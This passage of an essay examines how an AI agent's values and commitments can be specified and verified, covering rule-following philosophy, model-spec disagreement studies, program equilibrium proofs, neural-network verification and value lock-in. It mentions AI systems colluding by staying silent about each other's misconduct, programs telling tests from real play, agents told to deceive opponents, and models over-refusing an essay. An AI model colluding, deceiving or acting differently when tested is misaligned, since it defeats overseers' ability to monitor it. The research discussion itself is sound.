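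A practical negotiator who cares only about what the agent will do still needs an idea of what it values, because she can't read every entry in F and has to predict the ones she hasn't read. She also needs to know whether the agent will treat the removal of paused members as an error and repair it. Inspectors may be able to find that out from the code, because it is a question about conduct, but they could still disagree about whether the repair corrected the agent's value or changed it.

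### Facts that might settle the rule

Philosophers have proposed several facts that would make "plus" mean addition. If one of them does, a fact of the same kind might also settle what the agent's value requires for copies.

The most widely discussed proposal is that someone means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. This disposition has to be idealised, since some numbers are so large that nobody would live long enough to add them. Simon Blackburn compares it to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same sort of thing on Alpha Centauri, while a person who could add every number might need a brain the size of the universe. We don't conclude that she has the potential to be world chess champion just because she could beat Magnus Carlsen with a brain like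 that.

Code does better than a brain on this point. A program that adds column by column can use the same instructions for numbers with three digits or three trillion, and more memory doesn't make it a different program. But this idealisation removes only shortages and breakdowns. With unlimited memory, the program that forgets to carry will still give 28 for 19 + 19, and the equal-say agent will still count 700 votes to 600. Jared Warren suggests considering only stable answers given in normal conditions, such as when the speaker isn't drunk or exhausted, but the inspectors on both sides can agree that the agent was working normally.

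They might instead ask what the agent would conclude if it reflected on copies for a long time with all the relevant facts. But there are many ways to reflect, and if two lead to different rules, someone has to choose between them. A determinist who identifies the agent's values with F avoids this choice, but then the agent can never misapply its values.

In 1983, David Lewis defended a different answer. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit our use of them. Addition works the same way for all numbers, but quaddition switches at 57, which makes quadding "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness can apply to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also object that speakers know what they mean without working out what is natural. The second objection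 matters less to inspectors, who are outsiders and have to make inferences anyway.

Naturalness reasonably explains why nobody means quus, but it doesn't obviously favour either rule about copies. Neither the mind rule, which counts minds, nor the lineage rule, which counts origins, has an arbitrary switch like the one quus has at 57. The inspectors also can't equate naturalness with brevity, since Mindermann and Armstrong's strange explanations are brief too.

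On Kripke's own solution, no fact about a speaker considered alone makes it true that she means addition, but we may say that she does if her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does.

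On this view, the code never contained the standard of correctness, so the inspectors can't find it there. An agent that argues with voters about the register and accepts their corrections might take part in such a practice. Barman and colleagues contrast a human speaker with a language model under test, which faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A list of rulings that the negotiators approved at the start would be that kind of record.

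The community's practice settles what "plus" means because people agree about sums, but they don't yet agree about copies. It also isn't clear who belongs to the community. If each copy counts as a member, the community gains 300 members who may insist on the mind rule. But a community that doesn't count the copies separately has already adopted something like the lineage rule. George Wilson takes Kripke's argument to show that what we mean is settled only over time. If he is right, what the agent's value requires for copies was not yet settled when the inspectors read the code.

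Finally, the fact that someone means addition by "plus" may be basic, with no simpler explanation. Kripke thought this reply desperate because it leaves the fact mysterious. Boghossian is sympathetic to it for thoughts, but not for public language. He argues that if meaning is determinate, the non-semantic facts don't fix it. On this view, two agents with the same code, history and surroundings could mean different things by "person", and no inspection could tell them apart.

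Others say only that we can't explain meaning in other terms, so we may still be able to recognise it in practice. Alexander Miller holds that people learn to follow rules through training that almost always succeeds, partly because they naturally respond to it in similar ways. This gives us more reason to trust our understanding of one another than our understanding of an artificial agent.

### Whether the argument proves too much

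If Kripke's argument shows that nothing makes it true that an agent values equal say, it shows the same about the human negotiators. It would also leave every human value and promise unsettled, and even the arithmetic the negotiators use to count votes. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". That conclusion also seems to defeat itself, because a sceptic whose words mean nothing hasn't stated a conclusion. We are more certain that "plus" means addition than that every step of the argument is sound, so it is reasonable to think one of the steps fails, even if we can't say which.

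This is a good objection to using the argument to show that artificial agents are especially untrustworthy. A person's brain doesn't fix what "person" means any better than an agent's code does, and the code may be easier to study. A negotiator who refuses to deal with the agent for this reason should also refuse to deal with the other people at the table.

The objection doesn't show that there is a correct answer about the copies. We reject quus because we are already sure that 125 is the right answer, and we judge philosophical theories of meaning partly by whether they agree with it. Nobody is equally sure about the 300 copies. A person who says 68 plus 57 is 5 seems not to understand "plus", but two negotiators who disagree about the mind rule and the lineage rule may both understand "person". The case for indeterminacy here can rest on this difference instead of the sceptic's general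 argument.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this weaker problem in 1945. A term has *open texture* if it is clear in all familiar cases but may have no settled application in an unforeseen one. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. Our use of "cat" doesn't determine whether we should call it one. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which we can remove by making a term more precise, such as by defining "tall" as over 180 centimetres. A more precise definition of "cat" would still have open texture, because we can't foresee every case.

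The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to laws. He named two handicaps that lawmakers face, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The second, which is easier to overlook, means that lawmakers who haven't imagined a case usually haven't decided what they would want in it either. Caputo (2025) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that people who write rules for AI systems face the same problem as lawmakers, since both try to guide powerful decision-makers in situations they can't foresee.

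The negotiators who approved "every person has an equal say" may have wanted every mind to have a voice, and may also have wanted to stop anyone from gaining extra power by multiplying. A register of human voters achieved both aims, so they never had to choose between them.

*Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) gives an example from American football, which has a simpler set of rules. In the flying wedge, a whole team linked arms in a V in front of the player with the ball and charged. The rules allowed it, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have realised how much they valued these qualities until the wedge threatened to drive them out of the game.

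Badea and Artus draw the much stronger conclusion that any rule has infinitely many interpretations, so no rule given to a machine can contain the criteria for its own application. The wedge doesn't support this. There are endless ways to score a touchdown, but that doesn't give "touchdown" endless meanings. Everyone could also agree that the wedge was legal. But the wedge does show how a new case can force people to decide what they were aiming at.

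Judges have to decide such cases anyway. Hart thought that where the law runs out, a judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives", which then guides later judges. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, thought that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. To reach it, the judge should find the principles that fit past decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Hart would therefore say that the correct treatment of the copies is indeterminate until someone decides it, while Dworkin would say that there is already a correct treatment, even if nobody knows what it is.

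Even with Dworkin's method, the answer is hard to find in the code. The mind rule and the lineage rule both fit every election the agent has run, so the choice depends on which is morally better. Dworkin's judge must weigh abstract justice against the moral views of the community, and use her own judgement when they conflict. Caputo finds it unclear whether even a legal system staffed entirely by Dworkin's ideal judges would decide such cases consistently.

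On the practical side, Caputo considers two ways of telling an AI system what to do. *Constitutional AI* gives a model general principles, such as fairness, and relies on the model's understanding of them. *Case-based reasoning* gives it examples. In one version, experts discuss some initial cases and say which details would change their minds, such as whether many of the users are children. A language model then varies those details to create more cases, and members of the public judge an AI's responses to them.

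Caputo suggests that examples make a model's decisions more predictable by making its principles more specific. But Hart pointed out that examples have open texture too. A father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son how to behave hasn't shown him which features of the act to copy. Experts who had met only human voters would be unlikely to list the number of copies of a voter among the details that matter, and a contract they wrote would probably have the same gap.

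### Three readers of one specification

Companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, and researchers can test whether different readers apply them in the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) sampled 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. Language models then used these pairs to write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a short statement for a board meeting saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats.

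The researchers selected 300,000 varied scenarios and compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, or about 73%. Most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000, or about 23%.

The companies don't all train their models on the same document, so these figures don't show that a single text has several readings. A smaller but more relevant test in the same paper gave three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had each judge whether the same 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude found problems with 48.1% of the responses, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini with 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. On a standard measure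 of agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, the three together scored 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Spec, not to oversights.

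The researchers designed the scenarios to put principles in conflict, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may read more carefully. Disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no right answer, since one judge may have interpreted the text more accurately.

Agreement among models wouldn't be strong evidence that their answer is correct, either. In another scenario, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think all five violated the Spec by refusing, because it requires models to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

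OpenAI could settle the curriculum case by adding a sentence about omissions to the Spec. In Hart's terms, the company would be making a choice that the original text left open, even if everyone later read the new sentence as a clarification. The negotiators could likewise add a sentence about copies, provided someone still has the authority to do so when the copies appear.

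## How a bounded commitment can be checked in code

Besides valuing an equal say for everyone, the agent in the negotiation promised not to send any spacecraft past a stated distance for 100 years. Inspectors can check that promise without deciding how many persons the copies count as. Suppose the agent can start a spacecraft's engines only through one launch routine, which stops if the requested destination is past the limit and the 100 years aren't over. The inspectors have to show that this check is correct and that no other code can start the engines or alter the routine. Researchers have proved comparable facts about the core of a small operating system. The inspectors don't have to understand the rest of the agent, because the routine will block a forbidden launch regardless of what the agent has learned or why it requests the launch.

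Few agents would promise unconditionally to hold back, because an agent that held back while its rivals expanded would lose territory. Each would rather promise to hold back *if the others do*. Each agent's conduct then depends on what the others will do, and it is no longer obvious that anyone can prove anything about it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple game in which this difficulty arises.

### Programs that read each other before they act

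In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

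Whatever the other player does, defecting gains a player 1 unit and reduces the other player's payoff by 2. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 each would have got if both had cooperated.

In the *open-source* version, each player submits a program to play for them, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A program that never finishes can count as defecting. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. The term comes from a 2004 paper by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz.

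Several researchers since the 1980s have described essentially the same solution, a program that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It can make this comparison because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who replaces their copy with any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

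CliqueBot's commitment is reliable but very narrow. Adding a comment to one copy doesn't change how it runs, but the two programs will then defect against each other. So will two CliqueBots written in different programming languages. Designers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but they would have to work out in advance which ones to include. Parties who built their agents independently would almost never have matching programs.

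### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, a more flexible program, cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. It searches for a proof rather than running the other program because, if the other program also ran FairBot, each simulation would contain a further simulation and neither would ever finish. The proof has to use a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. We can use these axioms to reason about programs and proofs because both are finite texts, which we can encode as numbers.

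If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it. When two FairBots play each other, both proof searches succeed, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates" and B "the second program cooperates". Write □A for "A is provable in the system". The proof then goes as follows:

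1. The first program's code guarantees that if B is provable, A is true: □B → A. The second program's code guarantees □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. The system can prove the statement in step 3 for itself, because the argument uses only the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs.
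5. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system of this kind proves □P → P, for any statement P, then it also proves P. With "A and B" as P, the system proves that both programs cooperate.

A proof of cooperation therefore exists, so each program finds what it is looking for and cooperates.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" seems to express only ordinary trust in the system. Critch uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" only if it can prove the hypothesis itself.

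The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Such a sentence can be constructed for any P. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P", and by checking the proof of L it can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove P. Since we are assuming that the system proves □P → P, P follows. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves L. It can then prove that L is provable, and therefore proves P.

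A program's choices depend on which statement it tries to prove. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that looks more generous than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two copies of FairBot cooperate, with the two actions swapped. The researchers also solved, for their proof system, the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the names of the two actions turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Judging the programs by how friendly their code looks would give the wrong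 prediction in both cases.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such a program and gets 3. Before cooperating, it requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for this proof in a slightly stronger system, which also assumes that the first system is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and that search would succeed if the first system were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but the negotiators might not want to admit an agent that exploits anyone trusting enough to promise cooperation unconditionally.

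Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) extended this to a program that relies on simulation. This program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations contains 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and the others copy it. The drawback is that this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Oesterheld proved that it cooperates with FairBot and, after a small adjustment, with PrudentBot. None of these programs achieves mutual cooperation with CliqueBot.

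### Agents with limited computing time

As Oesterheld notes, FairBot in this form isn't strictly a program, since no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch's version, FairBot<sub>k</sub>, looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies do when k is extremely large. Without hints, all of them answered incorrectly at first, as he did.

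To find the right answer, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □<sub>n</sub> for "provable in at most n characters". Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

□<sub>f(k)</sub> p(k) → p(k)

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. If p(k) is "two copies of FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperate", it follows that they do cooperate once k is large enough. When k is too small for any proof to fit, both defect. Critch's result also covers pairs of different programs, provided that finding a short enough proof of the other's cooperation is sufficient to make each one cooperate.

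The theorem doesn't specify how large k must be. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem, along with whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. Critch's argument also relies on assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the strongest of these with a theorem about one fully specified system. The length of the internal check may grow as fast as the 16th power of the length of the original proof, which is still slow enough for the argument to work. They show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it.

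Even with a known threshold, the search would be a problem, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues accept that such a search is impractical to run, so they establish what the programs do by reasoning about them from outside. A bargainer could do the same, but the programs would still have to finish their own searches before acting.

### What the guarantee depends on

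FairBot's promise avoids the disputes about equal say largely because the game has two named actions. "Cooperates" means that the program outputs C, so nobody has to judge whether an output counts as cooperation. The program also acts only once, so it has no time to learn anything that would change it after the other program has read its code. A promise for 100 years covers many occasions to act, but if later learning can't alter the launch routine, what the inspectors proved about the routine in the first year will stay true for the whole period.

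The payoffs have to stay fixed for a different reason. FairBot's code doesn't use them, and the proof that two FairBots cooperate would work with any payoffs, but players submit FairBot because of them. If the payoff for mutual defection rose from 1 to 2.5, each player would do better to submit a program that always defects.

Because of Rice's theorem, the players have to accept that the check will reject some programs that would have kept the commitment. FairBot, for example, defects whenever it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, even if it would have.

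Finally, the code that each program reads must be the code that runs. Suppose each player can change what their program does without changing anything the other program can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if the players don't choose their programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The same applies if each program sees only how the other behaves in tests and the other can tell a test from the real game.

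### From a tournament to language models

In 2013, programmers held an online tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code and played it once. There were 21 entries. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, with the winner favouring defection. At least one entry appears to have waited nine seconds before defecting against most opponents, which would make it hard to simulate within the time limit. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the result as evidence that the attempts to analyse code failed badly. A second run might well have produced a different winner, because there were few entries, many of them were random and the scores were close, but even a lucky random program shouldn't beat 18 competitors if reading code gives them much of an advantage.

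Language models are much better at reading such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested several models on 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed all comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they also replaced every other name with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

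The researchers found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, so this question doesn't require a language model. The models are older than today's best, which may do better. Despite the 88% average, a reader might detect fewer than 88% of cheats, because someone could try many programs on the same model and submit one that it misread.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, they could see the opponent's previous program and the history of play, then rewrite their own program. Some agents had instructions to deceive, for example by writing misleading code, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs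 that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. This suits a game of many rounds, but parties who divide up galaxies once and for all have no earlier rounds to learn from. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try to formally verify any of the programs.

In Glass's game, one player decides whether to share a sum with the other or keep it all, and each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English rather than code. A language model reads both documents and determines what the first player's strategy implies. One of the nine strategies in the first tournament shares only with strategies that would share with it. When this strategy meets itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent with the rule, and the model chose sharing. Conditional strategies like this did better than those that always shared or always kept the money.

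This method works well despite differences in wording, which defeat CliqueBot. But it brings back the problem of interpretation, and Glass acknowledges that the model sometimes misreads cooperative strategies.

### Machine-checked proofs and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The result is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it in about two months. Readers don't have to trust those models, because the core program rejects any invalid proof. They do have to trust an existing library of logic and check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

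Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and 69 of these have a proved outcome. The other nine depend on an open question, which is roughly whether a system can prove, in about n characters, that no proof of n characters leads to a contradiction. PrudentBot raised the same difficulty, but here the proofs are limited in length and the programs have no stronger system to use. The work also corrected earlier researchers' claim that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. By Löb's theorem, this program defects against everyone once its limit is large enough.

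These are proofs about very small programs in a formal model. Duclaux and colleagues also studied the more realistic case in which programs know only part of each other's code. In their experiments, each program receives the probabilities that its opponent is one or another of eight possible programs. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes.

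When programs required a probability of 80% and learned about each other's behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 47%, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. All the simulated populations in which successful programs became more common ended in full cooperation at 48%. Programs that required a probability of 50% needed a transparency of only 14%, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved.

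In many settings, this cooperation would be harmful. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct, cooperating means keeping quiet. The negotiators face a similar danger, because once agents publish their code to win everyone's trust, some of them can also use it to make a reliable pact against the rest. The negotiators might prevent this by having independent inspectors read the code instead of showing it to every agent.

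### Verifying a neural network

Even when an agent's decisions come from a neural network, which has no "cooperate if" line to read, inspectors can sometimes prove that the network satisfies a bounded commitment. The best-known early example concerns ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft and other planes. Its designers had stored the best advice for each situation in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it.

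Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that give its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

One property says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The exact specification covers every situation in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, its heading is almost exactly opposite, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

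Each network contains 300 ReLUs, too many to check every pattern of on and off units. Katz and colleagues' tool searches for an input that would violate the property, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It proved that all 42 networks have the property, using 52,080 splits, or an average of 1,240 per network. This took 28,156 seconds of computing, just under eight hours.

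Other properties were harder. When the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed limit. The tool took about 110 hours to prove this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the remaining four. In the same sort of situation, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score. The tool checked 36 networks for this rule and found a specific input that breaks it in 35 of them.

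The proof for the approaching aircraft shows only that the network won't classify the situation as safe, not that the system prevents collisions. The property doesn't require a turn in the right direction, and at the speeds in the specification, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although a real computer rounds its numbers. The researchers proved only the property they had written down, and someone else has to judge whether that property is enough.

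Verification tools have improved greatly since then. The ACAS Xu properties became a standard set of 186 questions in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, and leading tools have answered nearly all of them. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. They could not change their tools' settings after the organisers released the final problems. The seventh competition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

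Many of the problems involve checking whether a small change to an input, such as slightly different colours in a picture, can change a network's answer. Like the ACAS Xu properties, they concern single decisions. Verifying a network that steers a machine over time is harder, because each decision affects the situation the network faces next. In a separate 2026 competition for systems of this kind, researchers applied four tools to 12 problems.

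The networks in these competitions are still far smaller than the largest language models. If the equal-say agent runs on a network as large as those models, its designers should put the promise about spacecraft in the launch routine, outside the network. The inspectors then have to verify only a few lines of ordinary code and the barriers around them, not the network.

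## Preserving a value through successors and stored judges

The launch routine can enforce the promise about spacecraft for 100 years because nothing the agent learns can alter it. An agent that looks after a galaxy for millions of years can't lock its whole mind this way, because it will have to learn, rebuild itself and create other agents to help. It might still be able to keep an open-ended value fixed, either by building only successors that it has proved will share its goals, or by storing a mind that understands the value and consulting it whenever a new case comes up.

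### Proving that a successor shares a goal

No general test can determine whether an arbitrary program will pursue a given goal, but an agent designing its own successor can choose a design that is easy to reason about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored this idea in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property *tiles* if each agent passes it on to its successor, as a pattern repeats across a tiled floor.

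In the basic case, the parent and the successor use the same proof system. The successor takes an action a only if it finds a proof of Safe(a), the statement that a will either achieve the goal or change nothing. The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code, so it knows that whenever the successor does a, □Safe(a) is true, where □ again means "provable in the system". But the parent wants to know that the action really is safe, and for that it needs another step:

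□Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a

Suppose a system proves, for every action a, that if it can prove Safe(a), then Safe(a) is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves Safe(a) for every action, including the disastrous ones. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent could avoid it by proving each action safe itself, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, and there would be little point in building a cleverer successor. The successor may still be reliable, and we may be quite sure from outside that the system proves only truths, but an agent reasoning within the system can't use that fact. An agent that wants to rely on its own later reasoning has the same problem.

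One remedy is for the parent to reason in a stronger system, which adds the assumption that whatever the successor's system proves is true. Each successor must then use a weaker system than its parent. An agent that starts ten levels up can have only ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Starting infinitely many levels up doesn't help, because any series of downward steps ends after finitely many.

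Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep the series going. The first uses an endless list of systems, in which system n relies on the next one unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number does, so every agent can rely on its successor. But the first system also proves that some number encodes a contradiction, so an agent using it would have to believe that set theory is inconsistent. In the second, an agent relies on its successors for k more steps, without knowing anything about k. We can make k as large as we like, but it isn't clear what the number would mean to the agent.

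Other researchers have changed the logic or restricted the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with a notion of what an agent may assert. This works if the successor only proves theorems for its parent, but the problem becomes much harder if the successor can act, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't hold in their logic, which removes the obstacle, but a parent would still need a positive reason to rely on its successor.

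### Agents that reason with probabilities

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle concerns proof and doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on his observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They count an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, choosing whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

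The simplest result is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one with rewriting. But because this agent plans everything in one enormous computation, it never has to rely on a later self that will work out something new.

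A more realistic agent makes each decision when it arises, and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is more than ⅔, and would do better if it could rewrite itself to press green both times.

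Demski and colleagues prove that this second kind of agent also has no reason to rewrite itself, but they have to assume that it never faces such traps and that each rewrite changes its response to only one situation. They also assume that the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption and finds that any error in the estimate carries over in full to the conclusion, so the agent may still want to rewrite itself unless such errors shrink to zero as it learns. Demski and colleagues hope for better theorems but expect even those to be "woefully unrealistic".

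*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's proofs about the outside world are also no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to start with assumed probabilities about its environment.

### A formula without its interpretation

If someone overcomes all these difficulties, each agent in a long series can prove that its successor will pursue the same goal. The proof takes that goal, a formula or a utility function, as given. The agent in the corridor could hand down the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 through a thousand generations without error. But when a successor discovers the fifth square, the proofs don't determine whether it should count from the left or the right.

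Preserving the formula is enough for the promise about spacecraft, because the formula contains everything the negotiators asked for. For equal say, preserving the formula preserves only the word "person" and whatever the first agent's code did with it. A successor with a new ontology will have to translate the formula, and its parent could approve the translation in advance only if the parent had a standard for correct translations.

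### Storing minds instead of rules

If the people who held a value were still around, one could ask them how it applies to a new case. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in 2022, argues that advanced AI would make something like this possible. It gives the Bible as an example of what writing alone can do. The people who wrote it had far more influence over later ages than people before them, but they didn't record enough of their views for us to determine what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. A later civilisation could store whole minds, which might be emulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing a value, and its awkward cases, with the people who held it. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk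 of extinction?*, MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to bring back the people who wrote their Constitution instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

Accidental damage is the easiest danger to deal with. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a century, independently of the others. With 11 copies, the chance that most of them flip is about 4 in 10 billion, and it falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method works for computation. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common result becomes the input to the next. A meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the copies have to be in many different places to keep the damage independent.

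This doesn't stop a mind from changing its values as it learns, because such a change can result from running the mind correctly. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose restarting the stored mind from its saved state for each case, so that the judge never accumulates experience from one case to the next. Each time, the judge learns only what it needs to know and gives a verdict. The institution can also run many copies at once, give them the facts in different orders and have them discuss their conclusions.

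The agents that do the everyday work can't forget everything before each decision, so the institution would reset them as often as their jobs allow. Some jobs, such as research, require long experience, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design.

All these agents could carry the value themselves, and supervisors could check that none of them had strayed too far from it. For a complex value, Finnveden and colleagues lean towards having a central group of judges interpret it, while supervisors check only that everyone else wants to do what the judges would tell them. That check is clearer, and an agent that isn't sure what the value requires can ask the judges. If agents everywhere interpreted the value for themselves, small differences in interpretation might lead to serious conflicts. The central group could fail, so there might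 be several groups, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on them. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so some colonies could be too far apart to consult each other. Each would carry the original value, along with fixed rules for settling differences if they ever met.

Some arguments or discoveries might still corrupt the judges or divide them permanently. The institution could then stop investigating, choose a poor but not catastrophic option, and build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome idea and keep everyone away from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological change. An incoherent value could last for a very long time if nobody was allowed to examine it.

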